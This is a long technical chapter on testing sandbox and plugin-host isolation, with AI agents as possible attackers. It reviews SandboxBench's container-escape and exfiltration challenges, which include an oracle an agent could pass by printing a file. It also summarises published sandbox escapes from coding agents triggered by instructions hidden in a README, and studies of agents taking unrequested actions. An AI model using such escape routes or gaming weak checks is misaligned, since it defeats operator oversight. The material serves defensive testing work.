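*SandboxBench*, part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations, uses an AI agent as the attacker, as SandboxEscapeBench does. In eight of its 15 challenges the agent tries to escape from a container, in three it tries to get data past network restrictions, and in four it looks for planted credentials, such as a fake cloud key in a settings file. Seven of the escape challenges use a deliberately misconfigured container, for example one that grants far too many rights. The eighth uses a default container with no known weakness.

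The escape challenges have a good oracle. The agent has to write a particular marker to a particular file on the machine outside its container, and a separate container checks whether the file is there. Reading the machine's files or describing the weakness isn't enough, and each challenge has its own marker, so one escape can't count twice. The oracle for sending data out is weaker. It checks the agent's output for a planted secret, assuming that an outside website echoed it back. But the secret is in a file inside the container, so an agent could apparently pass by printing that file, without sending any data out.

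When its instructions included hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, succeeded in 11 of the 15 challenges. In one of its four failures, the agent couldn't build the component it needed because the container lacked the necessary system files. In another, it was supposed to find credentials in a cloud service, but nobody had provided a stand-in for that service. Inspect Evals explains that "Contained" can mean either that the sandbox blocked the technique or that the agent never properly attempted it. Without a stand-in, the cloud challenge will give "Contained" even for a sandbox that blocks nothing. Before testing their own container, an operator can run the agent on the matching misconfigured one. If the agent escapes, both it and the marker work.

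Isolation tests can also be a small part of an evaluation of something else. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents deploy software on 136 tasks, and the agent must not be able to reach the program that grades it. An audit found that an early version exposed the control interface of the grader's container system to the agent's side. Ding and colleagues replaced that configuration, and live probes now check the isolation on every release. They state that the set-up is meant to stop accidental and opportunistic access and would not stop a hostile model that attacks the kernel. This statement belongs in the attacker field of an isolation claim, because an operator with a more hostile agent would need a different sandbox.

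### How a test passes when it should not

Crashed probes are the simplest kind of false pass and the easiest to prevent. Before release, every FDE-Bench task must go through several runs that should fail, such as one with a dummy agent that does nothing. Ding and colleagues count any of these runs that ends with an error as an error, never as the expected failure. The positive control catches crashed probes and also missing targets, such as the absent cloud service in SandboxBench, which look the same from inside the sandbox as blocked ones.

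A sandbox that logs a refusal while the effect happens anyway is harder to deal with. Suppose the probe tries to open a web page whose domain name contains a canary. The sandbox looks up the name, finds that the address isn't permitted and blocks the connection. It logs "denied", which is accurate for the connection, but the lookup has already delivered the canary to the engineers' name server. If the engineers relied on the sandbox's log, they would record a pass.

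Naeem and Henry studied a class of bugs in which refusals are especially misleading. A program checks that a file or folder is safe and then uses it, and an attacker swaps it for something else between the two steps. In one bug in runc, a widely used container runtime, the gap between the steps lasted at most about 28 microseconds in a typical run. In 2,000 attempts on a version known to be vulnerable, the attack succeeded 603 times, missed the gap 712 times, and was refused with an error 685 times. A single attempt therefore had about a one in three chance of being refused even though the program was vulnerable. Chronos pauses the program between the check and the use until the swap is complete, and with this pause the attack worked in all 100 runs.

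They also compared Chronos with two simpler checkers that looked only at whether the harmful effect appeared. Over 3,061 recorded runs, the simpler checkers labelled a vulnerable program as fixed 902 and 862 times, while Chronos never did. Most of these errors come from trials in which the attack had failed to take place in time, often by design, so the proportion doesn't show how often an ordinary suite makes this mistake. The errors do show that the absence of an effect is almost no evidence of a fix until the tester has established that the attack took place. Chronos also counts a program as vulnerable if it uses the swapped file and only afterwards detects the swap and stops, since the later check can't undo the use.

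False alarms are less dangerous but waste time. They usually come from a canary left over from a previous run, so each run needs new canaries.

### Opening routes on purpose

A positive control shows that one test can detect one open route. To measure a whole suite, the engineers can seed faults. One engineer opens routes in a copy of the sandbox, and a colleague who doesn't know which routes are open runs the suite.

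Suppose they prepare 20 such faults, three for each of six families and two for the seventh. They open them one at a time, because if several were open at once, detecting one could hide a failure to detect another. The suite detects 17, a score of 85 per cent. It misses a second name server that accepts lookups, a temporary folder that survives the session, and a missing limit on the number of processes. The probe for the process limit stopped after ten seconds, too soon to detect the fault. The three misses are more useful than the score because each identifies a probe to repair.

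Twenty faults also give a rough score. Even if they were a random sample of the ways in which the sandbox could fail, detecting 17 of them would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 64 to 95 per cent, and detecting all 20 with a rate as low as 84 per cent. The score is also likely to be too high, because the engineers can only seed faults that they have thought of, and the others are probably harder for their suite to detect. It helps if the person who seeds the faults didn't write the probes. After the repairs the engineers also need new faults, because they will have repaired the suite to detect the old ones.

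Old vulnerabilities are a good source of seeds. Naeem and Henry took the fixes for three of these and undid them in 13 ways, then ran each version 20 times. Eight versions put the bug back where Chronos was monitoring, and it labelled all 160 runs vulnerable. The other five moved the bug to a call that Chronos didn't monitor, and those 100 runs came out as indeterminate. A suite with only "pass" and "fail" results could easily have passed them.

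The testing tool can have faults of its own, so Naeem and Henry also injected 23 faults into the steps Chronos uses to control a run. None produced a wrong verdict of "vulnerable" or "fixed". Ding and colleagues similarly checked the attacks on their grader by pairing each one with a grader they had weakened on purpose, to confirm that the attack would work if the defence were missing. Without this check, the failure of three attacks might only have meant that they were badly written.

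### Comparing two runs

Canaries reveal data that leaves in recognisable form. They would miss the leak about Ben's customer Harlow, because it was the choice of error message that revealed the information. To find such leaks, the engineers have to automate the two-run comparison and repeat it with many probes and sets of invoices.

Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) showed on a very small scale, in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, that the choice of probes makes a great difference. They tested a simple imaginary computer that labels every number as public or secret and is supposed to keep the secret numbers from influencing the public ones. The tester generates a random program, makes a copy in which only the secret numbers differ, runs both and compares the public memory at the end. It uses a copy because two independent random programs would almost never agree on their public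 parts. Hriţcu and colleagues introduced six faults into the computer's rules, one at a time, and measured how long the tests took to find each.

When instructions were picked at random, the programs ran for an average of 0.47 steps before they stopped, usually because the first instruction needed data that wasn't there yet. The tester discarded 79 per cent of the pairs because at least one program hadn't finished properly. Given five minutes per fault, this method found four of the six faults. The best method executed each program while building it and added only instructions that wouldn't crash at that point. Its programs ran for more than 11 steps, and the tester discarded only 4 per cent of the pairs. It found all six faults, and the hardest took an average of 1.2 seconds to find, although it ran only about 3,300 tests per second, compared with 24,000 for the random method.

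A sandbox probe that stops at the first "permission denied" resembles those half-step programs. It has to get far enough to do something that Ben's data could influence, such as filling the disk or requesting a file by a guessed name. The engineers should therefore report how many pairs got that far as well as how many they ran, because even ten thousand matching pairs give very little evidence of isolation if the probe crashed in nearly all of them.

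Because runs also differ by chance, the engineers have to compare frequencies. Suppose Ana's plugin gets a "disk full" error in 12 of 40 runs with the first set of Ben's invoices and in 3 of 40 with the second. Pearson's chi-squared test compares these counts with the 7.5 errors per set expected if the invoices made no difference. The result is 6.6. Chance alone would produce a value that large about once in a hundred comparisons, so a suite that makes a thousand comparisons will get about ten such results from noise.

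Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, solved this problem by repeating measurements only for suspicious cases. They tested whether processors leak data between virtual machines, between the kernel and ordinary programs, and between programs. Their tool measures each input 15 times. If two inputs that differ only in the secret seem to give different results, it repeats the measurements with samples of 40, 160 and 320, and reports a leak only if the difference persists throughout. The 304 test campaigns, run on six processors, took 88 machine-days, covered almost 30 million programs and produced two false alarms. They found four new leaks, one of which let a virtual machine read another's memory one bit at a time on a recent AMD processor. AMD has since released mitigations.

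Oleksenko and colleagues used known leaks as their seeded faults, and their tool found all six types that could occur in the set-up. It also showed that an earlier proposed patch for one of them, which had nearly been included in Linux, didn't work. But when they repeated the successful searches with other random programs, 4 per cent of the repeats missed the leak. A random suite therefore has a detection rate for each fault, and a single clean run may have missed a fault by chance.

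The method used by Oleksenko and colleagues also accounts for permitted flows. Operating systems commonly let one program find out which memory addresses another has used, so they compare only pairs of runs in which those addresses are the same. Any remaining difference must come from something else. The engineers can treat the billing service the same way. It is allowed to learn the invoice number, so they compare runs with the same number but different invoice contents. If the request to the billing service changes, the plugin is sending more than the number.

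The same comparison can test integrity if the tester varies the probe's behaviour instead of Ben's data. In *KIT*, Liu, Gong and Fonseca (2023) looked for this kind of interference between containers, where one container's actions change the results of another's system calls. They found nine such bugs in Linux kernel 5.13, six of which have been confirmed. All nine were logic errors, so container isolation can fail even without a hardware weakness.

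### A sandbox around the sandbox

A successful probe may do the damage it was meant to rule out. Rabin and colleagues avoided this by using their harmless substitutes, but they never observed the real effect. The alternative is to run the real action inside a second sandbox. The engineers put the whole test, including the sandbox under test, in a disposable virtual machine with invented data, no real credentials and no access to the firm's network. This second sandbox is close to essential when the attacker is an AI agent. SandboxBench gives the agent control of the container system in some challenges, and a successful escape writes to the machine that runs the containers. Inspect Evals doesn't start the benchmark until the user has explicitly acknowledged the risks.

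The second sandbox can cause false passes. If it blocks all outgoing traffic and the listener is on the public internet, no canary will reach the listener, even if the inner sandbox blocks nothing. The listener and the name server should therefore be outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one. The positive control would expose a mistake here if the engineers run it with both layers in place. The test should stop at once if a canary also gets past the outer layer.

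The two layers should also work differently. If both are containers on the same kernel, one kernel bug may defeat both. If the container is inside a virtual machine, an attacker who escapes the container still has to escape the virtual machine, which is a different problem. The extra layer changes how fast code runs, so the engineers can't use a nested test to check the two-second limit in claim C. They have to measure it again on a machine like the production server, with a probe that can at worst slow that machine down.

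## How the calls between plugin and host are assessed

The third premise of the engineers' argument is that their tests covered every route. The most direct route is a call that the sandbox permits. File and network probes can't test this route because they only check whether the plugin can bypass the host, and a permitted call is a request to the host.

Suppose Ana's firm removes the folder and the network connection from the invoice plugin's sandbox and instead gives the plugin four host calls: list a folder, read an invoice, check a payment with the billing service, and collect the result later if that check is slow. The earlier file and network probes will now give even better results, since the sandbox no longer has a folder or a network connection. But whether Ana's plugin can learn about Ben's invoices depends mainly on the code behind the four calls.

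### Listing the calls and writing their contracts

An API boundary assessment starts with an inventory of everything that crosses the boundary in either direction. Engineers can compile it from the documentation, the part of the host's code that receives requests, and a recording of ordinary traffic. They should look hardest at calls that appear in the code or the traffic but not in the documentation, such as a debugging call or one kept for an old plugin, because probably nobody has decided who may use them.

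For an MCP server, the inventory includes more than the list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), a server can also answer a call with a question for the user, return a handle for a long-running task, or supply an interactive page for the host to display. Three older features are now deprecated, including sampling, through which a server asks the host's model to generate text. They will still work in every version that the project publishes within a year, so they belong in the inventory wherever the host supports them. A new rule makes the assessment easier by allowing a server to send the client a request only while handling one from that client. Testers can check this with a server that asks the user a question when nobody has called it.

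The engineers then write a contract for each call, which states who may make it, whose authority the host uses, which arguments it accepts, what comes back and what else happens. For the payment check, the contract might read as follows:

- Caller: the invoice plugin, in a user's active session.
- Authority: the firm's billing key, which the host holds, used only for that user's invoices.
- Arguments: one six-digit number, which must belong to an invoice in the user's folder.
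- Data returned: "paid", "unpaid", "not found" or a handle.
- Side effects: one query to the billing service and one line in the host's log, without the key.

Contracts should state what is allowed, because lists of what is forbidden tend to leave gaps. One of the 39 papers surveyed in Rashidi's *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

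Some tools can write part of the contract automatically. Rashidi describes AgentBound, which derives permissions for an MCP server from the server's source code. This saves work if the server's author is honest, but a malicious author's permissions may include whatever any hostile code needs, so somebody still has to compare them with the plugin's task. A test against a wrong contract will pass when the host does the wrong thing, and Rashidi observes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy itself.

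### Thirty-six expected answers

The contracts can be turned into an authorisation matrix. The engineers combine the four calls with three identities (Ana's session, Ben's session and no session) and three classes of argument (in scope, out of scope and malformed), which gives 36 cells. They write the expected answer in each cell before they run anything. The twelve cells for Ana's session are:

| Host call | In scope | Out of scope | Malformed |
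|---|---|---|---|
| List a folder | Names of Ana's invoices | Ben's folder: "not found" | A name a million characters long: "invalid request" |
| Read an invoice | Contents of invoice 114 | Ben's invoice to Harlow: "not found" | A list in place of one name: "invalid request" |
| Check a payment | Status of invoice 114, or a handle | The number of one of Ben's invoices: "not found" | A negative number: "invalid request" |
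| Collect a result | Result of Ana's own check | A handle from Ben's session: "not found" | An empty handle: "invalid request" |

The cells for Ben's session are the same with the users swapped. With no session, the expected answer is "not authorised" in all twelve cells. A caller without a session owns nothing, so the testers use Ana's data for the "in scope" column and Ben's for the "out of scope" one. Such a caller could be a helper process that keeps running after Ana's session ends. Eight of the 36 cells should therefore return data and the other 28 a refusal.

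Writing the expected answers before the test matters because many wrong answers look reasonable afterwards. An engineer who saw "permission denied" for Ben's invoice to Harlow would probably accept it as a proper refusal, although it reveals that the invoice exists. If the cell already contains "not found", and the wording must match the reply for an invoice that doesn't exist, "permission denied" counts as a failure.

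The matrix also contains most of its own positive controls. If a request from Ana's session for Ben's invoice returns "not found", the invoice might really be missing. Getting the invoice with the same request from Ben's session rules this out. The 28 refusals are very weak evidence of isolation unless the eight cells that should return data do so.

The testers should also check what the host did, because it may query the billing service about Ben's invoice before refusing the request. A stand-in for the billing service can record every query. The host's own log isn't enough. For example, Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which describes its toolkit for controlling agents, acknowledges that the toolkit's audit log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

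Recording which component refused a call also helps. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, tested an insurance-style claims agent on Microsoft's Foundry platform and labelled each result with what enforces the limit. If the billing service rejects Ben's invoice number, the test passes, but the host's own check may still be missing, and a change at the billing service would expose that gap.

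Two cells show what the other probes would miss. In the first, Ana's plugin submits the number of one of Ben's invoices to check whether it has been paid. If the host confirms only that the number has six digits before sending it to the billing service with the firm's key, the service replies "paid", because the key is valid for the whole firm. The plugin then knows that Ben's customer has paid, although no code opened a file and the only connection went from the host to an address that the firm allows.

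In the second, a leftover process with no session collects a result using one of Ana's old handles. The host keeps results in its own memory and looks them up by handle without checking the caller. It returns Ana's result without accessing a file or the network, so neither kind of probe could detect the fault.

### Whose authority the host uses

In the payment cell, the host has more authority than the plugin and uses it on the plugin's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same fault in a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named a file in that directory that held the system's billing records, which the user had no right to change, and the compiler overwrote them. Nothing in the request indicated that the compiler's permission was only for writing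 its statistics.

A missing check of this kind is called broken object level authorisation. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, put it first in its 2023 list for APIs. A program with this weakness checks that the caller may use a function, but not that the caller may use it on a particular object. For instance, Ana's plugin may be allowed to check only her payments, but the program would let it check Ben's too. An ordinary login test won't find the fault, because Ana is logged in and is allowed to call the function.

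MCP's authorisation rules deal with one form of the confused deputy. A client proves its permission with an access token, a string that an authorisation server issues with the user's approval. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an MCP server to verify that each token was meant for that server, and not to accept or pass on any others. Without these rules, a hostile calendar server could use the token Ana gave it at the invoice server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces the July 2026 requirements to earlier failures of this kind. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also warns that MCP proxy servers, which stand between a client and another service, can become confused deputies. If the firm's calls use access tokens, testers can add a fourth identity to the matrix, a caller with Ana's token for the calendar server. In each of the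 twelve new cells, the invoice server should return the standard code for an invalid token.

These rules mostly don't control access to individual objects. A token carries scopes, which name kinds of permission, but a scope such as "files:read" doesn't distinguish Ana's files from Ben's. A server may use a request's arguments to decide which scopes it needs, but it doesn't have to, so it could follow every token rule and still fail the whole "out of scope" column. Authorisation is also optional in MCP. Local servers that communicate with the host through standard input and output should not use this scheme, and should get their credentials from their environment instead. If one such server handles both Ana and Ben, it needs another way to tell them apart, and the simplest is to run a separate copy for each user.

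The best repair is often to remove the argument. If the host takes the folder from the session, the plugin can't name Ben's folder, and the "out of scope" cell for listing disappears. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and grant permission to use it. With a capability for Ana's folder, the plugin couldn't use the host's wider access by naming something else. MCP's designers removed a call that listed all running tasks because, without sessions, they saw no safe way to restrict the list to the right caller.

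A handle is a weak capability. Model Context Protocol presents the model's ability to combine handles across tools as an advantage, but this also puts each handle in the model's context, where other plugins may be able to get it. The cells for collecting results therefore have to include a case where a caller presents a valid handle that was issued to another caller.

### When the check comes before the change

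A host can check the right thing and still act wrongly if that thing changes between the check and the action. In the container bug that Naeem and Henry studied, this time-of-check gap lasted microseconds, but at the boundary between plugin and host it can last minutes or days.

Rashidi describes two flaws in the coding agent Claude Code, which asks users whether they trust a project when they open it. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from the project before the user had accepted, and a later flaw allowed a malicious project to send out data, including API keys, before the user confirmed trust. Anthropic has fixed both. The prompt itself may have worked correctly in each case, so a test that clicked "no" and checked for a refusal could have passed. The test has to check whether the project can run code or send data before the user answers the prompt.

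MCP's new way of asking the user a question creates a similar gap. In the protocol's example, a server sends the question "Delete 3 files?" with a block of encoded data that contains the file names. The client gets the user's answer, then repeats the original call with the answer and the block. Because the block passes through the client, the server should not assume that it comes back unchanged. A tester can approve the deletion of three files, substitute a different list, and check that the server deletes nothing. A server can guard against this substitution by signing the block and verifying the signature when the block returns.

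One program may also check one part of a message while another acts on a different part. Requests under the July 2026 rules name the tool in a header as well as in the body, so a gateway can direct traffic without reading the body. If the header names the calendar and the body names the invoice tool, a gateway that applies its rules to the header will approve the wrong call. Servers must reject such mismatches, and the firm needs to test that they do, because the gateway's decision depends on it.

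Revoked permission is the case firms are most likely to meet. Wiggers quotes a practitioner who suggests taking away a parent agent's access while a second agent, which it started, still has a tool call waiting, and then verifying that the call has no unauthorised effect. The result depends on whether policy changes apply to sessions already running. In Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), a draft specification for the company's toolkit, they don't, because each session gets its own copy of the policy when it starts. This keeps a session consistent, but a permission that an administrator withdraws from the policy at noon may remain in force for a session that began at eleven. Either behaviour can be reasonable, so the contract has to state which one the firm expects. For a dismissed employee, it should probably be immediate withdrawal.

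Permissions can also build up. When an MCP client needs another scope, it requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one, so a session that once needed to write a file may still be able to an hour later. Rashidi describes a system, PORTICO, that issues permissions for one subtask and withdraws them when the subtask ends. To check whether a permission outlasts its task, a tester can approve a single write, wait until the task is over, and try to write again.

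Defences against time-of-check faults in agents are still limited. In a benchmark of 66 tasks, which Rashidi also covers, three defences together reduced the share of runs in which agents acted on stale information from 12 to 8 per cent. An agent that reads a balance and then pays a bill has no lock on the balance, so the balance can change before the payment. For the invoice plugin, the host can often avoid this gap by combining the check and the action, for example by looking up an invoice's owner in the same operation that reads the invoice.

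### Credentials within the plugin's reach

These checks assume that the plugin has to go through the host. If the plugin obtains the firm's billing key and can reach the billing service, it can make any request the key allows, regardless of the contract. In the four-call design the host keeps the key, which is one of the strongest reasons to choose that design.

A local MCP server often can't avoid holding a credential, because the protocol specifies that it should take one from its environment. Rabin and colleagues found keys in the environment when they tested the Dyff sandbox. The server's key should therefore give access only to Ana's invoices and expire soon. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that receives an email token for one task and keeps it during the next, which doesn't involve email. Microsoft's toolkit doesn't track or withdraw such tokens, so anyone who takes over the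 agent during the second task also gets access to the email account.

Logs are easy to overlook when assessing these calls. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), a self-assessment of the same toolkit, reported that the toolkit's audit log stored the full arguments of every tool call by default, including any passwords or tokens. It described this as the most reliable way for data to leak from the toolkit, because the log is always running.

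A host can also send a credential to the wrong party. Because one MCP host deals with many servers, a hostile server may try to make it send a login code meant for somebody else. The July 2026 rules require clients to compare the issuer named in a login response with the one they recorded at the start. This gives four cases to test, depending on whether the response names an issuer and whether the authorisation server said it would. If the response names an issuer, the client must always compare it. If the name is missing when the server said it would include one, the client must reject the response. If the name is missing and the server had not said it would include one, the client carries on, and the check gives no protection. The project expects to make the name compulsory in a later version. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that clients must also keep the credentials they register with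 one authorisation server separate from those for another.

The engineers put a different canary key in each place where a real one might be: the environment, the host's memory, a request header and a settings file. They then search for these keys in everything the plugin received and everything the host wrote, including error messages. Because each key is different, the engineers can tell where a leaked key came from.

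### Sequences of calls

The matrix tests one call at a time, but many faults take several calls to trigger. There are 1,296 ordered pairs of cells and 46,656 ordered triples, but most are useless, such as those that collect the result of a payment check before anyone has requested the check.

*RESTler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2019) addresses this problem for web services with a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of unusual inputs. The fuzzer uses the description of a service's API to identify which calls need the results of others. If one call returns an identifier and another takes it as an argument, the fuzzer makes them in that order. It also stops extending a sequence of calls that the service always rejects. It found 28 bugs in GitLab, a service for storing code, and several more in each of the Microsoft cloud services tested.

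Those results are mainly about robustness. The original tool looked for internal server errors, so it would miss a case where Ana's plugin gets Ben's payment status and the host returns a normal reply. The same three researchers added rules for such cases in *Checking Security Properties of Cloud Service REST APIs* (2020). One rule is that a user must not be able to reach what another user created. Another is that nobody should be able to reach something after its owner has deleted it. The extended tool tries to break each rule during a sequence of requests, and it found new bugs in Microsoft services already in production.

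For Ana's firm, the first rule automates the tests in the "out of scope" column at every point in a sequence. The second adds a test that the matrix lacks, in which Ana starts a payment check, cancels it, and then tries to collect the result. The engineers can write such sequences by hand for four host calls, but they would need a generator for a host with a hundred.

A sequence of calls can be harmful even if each call is allowed. In Microsoft's example, an agent with permission to read a database and post to a chat service can post the customer list to a public channel. Microsoft's toolkit checks each action separately and doesn't detect the combination. To find this kind of fault, testers need to follow the data. They can put a canary in an invoice, let the plugin make calls freely, and look for the canary in everything that leaves through a permitted call. If the plugin might disguise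 the data, they can use the two-run comparison instead.

The matrix also can't show whether Ana wanted a call at all. Rashidi reports a study of about 7,500 runs in which coding agents took permitted actions that nobody had requested. For Claude Code, the rate rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent when the researchers removed from the prompt a sentence stating the authorised scope. A host that permits those calls is following its contract, so the remedy is a narrower contract for each task.

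### Replies that attack the host

The host also has to read whatever the plugin returns, and the host's code runs outside the sandbox with far more access than the plugin. An escape may therefore start with a reply that the host handles badly.

In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in ordinary software. Developers often divide an existing program into compartments so that a fault in one can't damage the others. The functions on each side were written to accept each other's data without checking it, and they usually still do after the split. The researchers' fuzzer, ConfFuzz, acts as a hostile compartment and changes the data passed to the other side while the program runs. It found 629 vulnerabilities in 25 popular applications with 36 possible boundaries. One attack extracted secret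 keys that a compartment was supposed to protect.

The researchers found no correlation between the size of an interface and the number of vulnerabilities, so an interface with four host calls is not necessarily safer than one with forty. A small interface is easier to assess completely, but the complexity of the exchanged data and how much the receiving code takes for granted matter more. Most of the boundaries that produced the 629 cases had never existed in practice, because the researchers drew them through programs that weren't designed to protect one part from another. Interfaces designed for untrusted plugins should do better, but a host that was built for trusted extensions and sandboxed later is much closer to what the researchers tested.

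Later work, including the test tool for protected containers described earlier, has applied the approach to stronger boundaries, where each side may have reason to distrust the other.

The July 2026 version of MCP allows several new kinds of reply for testers to try. A tool's structured results, which used to be objects with named fields, can now be any JSON value, so a host written for the old rule may mishandle a bare number or a list. Tool descriptions can now use more complex schemas (formal descriptions of the arguments a tool accepts), which may refer to other documents. A host must not fetch an outside document automatically, and it should limit schema depth and the time spent checking each schema. To test the first rule, testers put the address of their own listener in a schema and see whether the host contacts it. If it does, a plugin with no network access has caused the host to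 open a connection from outside the sandbox.

Lists and resources also come with a label that indicates whether the host may share them between users. A faulty server could mark Ana's invoice list as shareable, and the host might then give it to Ben from its cache without calling the server again. To test for this, the tester has the server deliberately mislabel a private list, then requests the same list from Ben's session. The safest host would keep a separate cache for each user regardless of the label.

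The tools that check a protocol can also fall behind as it gains new features. Microsoft's self-assessment from April 2026 found that its scanner for suspicious schemas examined only the top level and didn't follow references or combinations of schemas. MCP now allows both in tool definitions.

A reply that is harmless to the host's own code can still be dangerous to whatever reads it next, so these later readers need separate tests. For example, a program may later open a file the plugin was allowed to write, or the language model may follow instructions in a tool's result.

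### Complete mediation

Even a correct check can't stop calls that bypass it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called the necessary property complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of a check, because the authority may have changed since. By this definition, most of the time-of-check faults above are also failures of mediation.

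Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that MCP has no built-in checkpoint where a policy is evaluated before a call runs, and offers the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, mentioned above, to fill the gap. Microsoft (2026) listed more than 9,500 tests when it presented the toolkit in April. The self-assessment from the same month examined version 1.1.0 against ten common risks of language-model applications, with references to lines of code and attempts to bypass each defence. For six of the ten risks, the toolkit contained code to detect a problem, but the main enforcement path never called it.

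For example, the toolkit had a prompt injection detector, but none of its adapters for agent frameworks called the detector before an action. A rate limiter used a correct algorithm, but nothing invoked it. A scanner could recognise tool descriptions that had changed since approval, but the gateway that allows or blocks calls didn't use its findings. The check that ran after each action always returned "allowed", even when it measured a problem. Each of these parts could pass its own tests, because those tests call it directly.

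The gateway did enforce its lists of allowed and forbidden tools, and the adapter for one framework, Semantic Kernel, could stop an agent automatically. Microsoft explained that it had deliberately separated detection from enforcement so that operators could choose what to block. That is a fair reason, but an operator who assumes that the toolkit blocks whatever it detects will be wrong.

The same gap appears in Microsoft's *Integration Tiers*, an undated guide to installing the toolkit. It lists five modules, including the injection detector and the rate limiter, that enforce nothing until developers connect them. It also explains that the simplest installation, which runs the toolkit as a separate program beside the agent, doesn't intercept calls. The software that directs the agent has to request permission from the toolkit each time, so an agent that bypasses that software also bypasses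 the toolkit. Two firms with the same version can therefore have very different protection, depending on a few dozen lines of code that each has written.

Missing settings can have the same effect as missing connections. Microsoft warns that if nobody has loaded a policy, the toolkit allows every action, and a dashboard may still describe the agent as "governed". If an error occurs during a policy check, the toolkit refuses the action. A test that only breaks the policy file could therefore pass without revealing that forgetting the file, a more likely mistake, would allow every action.

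Enforcement before every call can work well. Rashidi reports that one system, the Open Agent Passport, reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6 per cent to zero under a strict policy. The result assumes that nobody has compromised the enforcement software.

The engineers at Ana's firm can test mediation with two extra runs of the matrix. For the first, they load a policy that denies everything. The eight cells that normally return data should now return refusals, and any call that still succeeds bypasses the check. They should include calls from retries, caches and interactive pages, because developers often add those paths later. For the second run, they remove the policy, and all 36 cells should again return refusals.

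Neither run can reveal a path that is missing from the inventory, so the engineers have to rely on the design to check for one. If the sandbox has a single channel to the host, and one small piece of code receives everything on it and rejects any call it doesn't recognise, they can read that code to see whether an unlisted call could get through. If each of the four calls has its own entrance to the host, they have to show that there is no fifth entrance.

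## Exits through trusted programs and shared services

The invoice plugin could pass every test of its host calls and still get Ben's invoices through a program outside the sandbox. Suppose Ana wants a monthly report, and the firm adds a fifth host call that saves a spreadsheet in the current user's folder. The engineers extend the matrix to cover the new call, and every test gives the expected result. But the matrix doesn't cover what happens after the host saves the file, when other programs open it.

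### A plugin's indirect reach

To find those programs, the engineers can draw a graph in which every program, folder and service is a point, and an arrow shows that information may pass from one point to another. Arrows lead from the plugin to whatever reads its output and to each service it may contact, and a service that replies has an arrow back. The plugin's indirect reach is every point that can be reached by following arrows from it, over any number of steps.

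The invoice plugin connects directly only to the host. From the host, arrows lead to the billing service, the language model, the host's log and Ana's folder. (The language model needs separate tests, because any text it reads may change what it does next.) Three more programs read Ana's folder: the spreadsheet program on her laptop, a backup program, and a converter that runs on the file server every night and makes a PDF of each new spreadsheet for the firm's accountant. The converter works for everyone in the firm, so it can read every user's folder.

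A spreadsheet can refer to cells in other files. If the plugin saves a report that refers to Ben's customer list, the converter looks up the reference, puts Ben's customers in the PDF and saves the PDF beside the report in Ana's folder. The next day, the plugin reads the PDF through the host's call for reading Ana's files. Although the firm permits every step, the plugin's access to Ben's customers violates claim A.

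None of the earlier tests would detect this. The plugin never requests anything of Ben's from the host, so the matrix is correct. Nothing inside the sandbox opens Ben's folder, so the file probes fail as they should. The converter is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it uses its own access on behalf of whoever wrote the spreadsheet. A two-run comparison could reveal the leak only if the test set-up includes the converter and the testers wait until the next morning.

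An arrow shows only that information may pass. The backup program copies the spreadsheet without interpreting it, so it probably won't follow the reference. The graph therefore contains more paths than an attacker can use, and the engineers need tests to find out which work.

### Seven ways out of coding agents' sandboxes

Coding agents can indirectly affect much more than the invoice plugin can, because they work in a developer's project folder, where many programs on the developer's machine act on files automatically. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), who work for the security company Pillar, described seven ways out of the sandbox in four products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the sandbox itself stayed intact. The agent wrote something it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside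 the sandbox later ran it or treated it as safe. An attacker could trigger this by hiding an instruction in a project's README file.

| Product | What the agent could do inside the rules | What happened outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Change the project's own copy of the Python interpreter | The editor's Python extension ran it while looking for interpreters | Fixed |
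| Cursor | Store settings for Git, the version-control program, under an unusual name | The editor's Git extension ran a command from them | Fixed |
| Cursor | Write a settings file for hooks | The host ran the hook's command | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Write a settings file for the editor's tasks | The host later ran the task | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Contact Docker, a container manager with high privileges | Docker did work that the agent had no right to do | Fixed |
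| Codex CLI | Run a Git command from a list of safe commands | The command's arguments made it do more than read | Fixed, with a bounty |
| Antigravity | Use macOS features missing from a list of forbidden ones | Code ran outside the sandbox | Google lowered the severity |

Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four failure modes. In the first four rows, a settings file in the project was in effect a program, and the host ran it. In the Docker case, a privileged background program accepted requests from the agent, so the sandbox was only as strong as that program's rules. Codex CLI allowed the Git command based on its name, without checking its arguments. In the last finding, the sandbox blocked only the operations on a list, and the list was incomplete.

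The graph would help with the first five rows. The other two look more like faults in the boundary. A contract that specified the permitted arguments would have stopped the Git command, and a sandbox that forbade everything by default would have been much less likely to leave the macOS features open.

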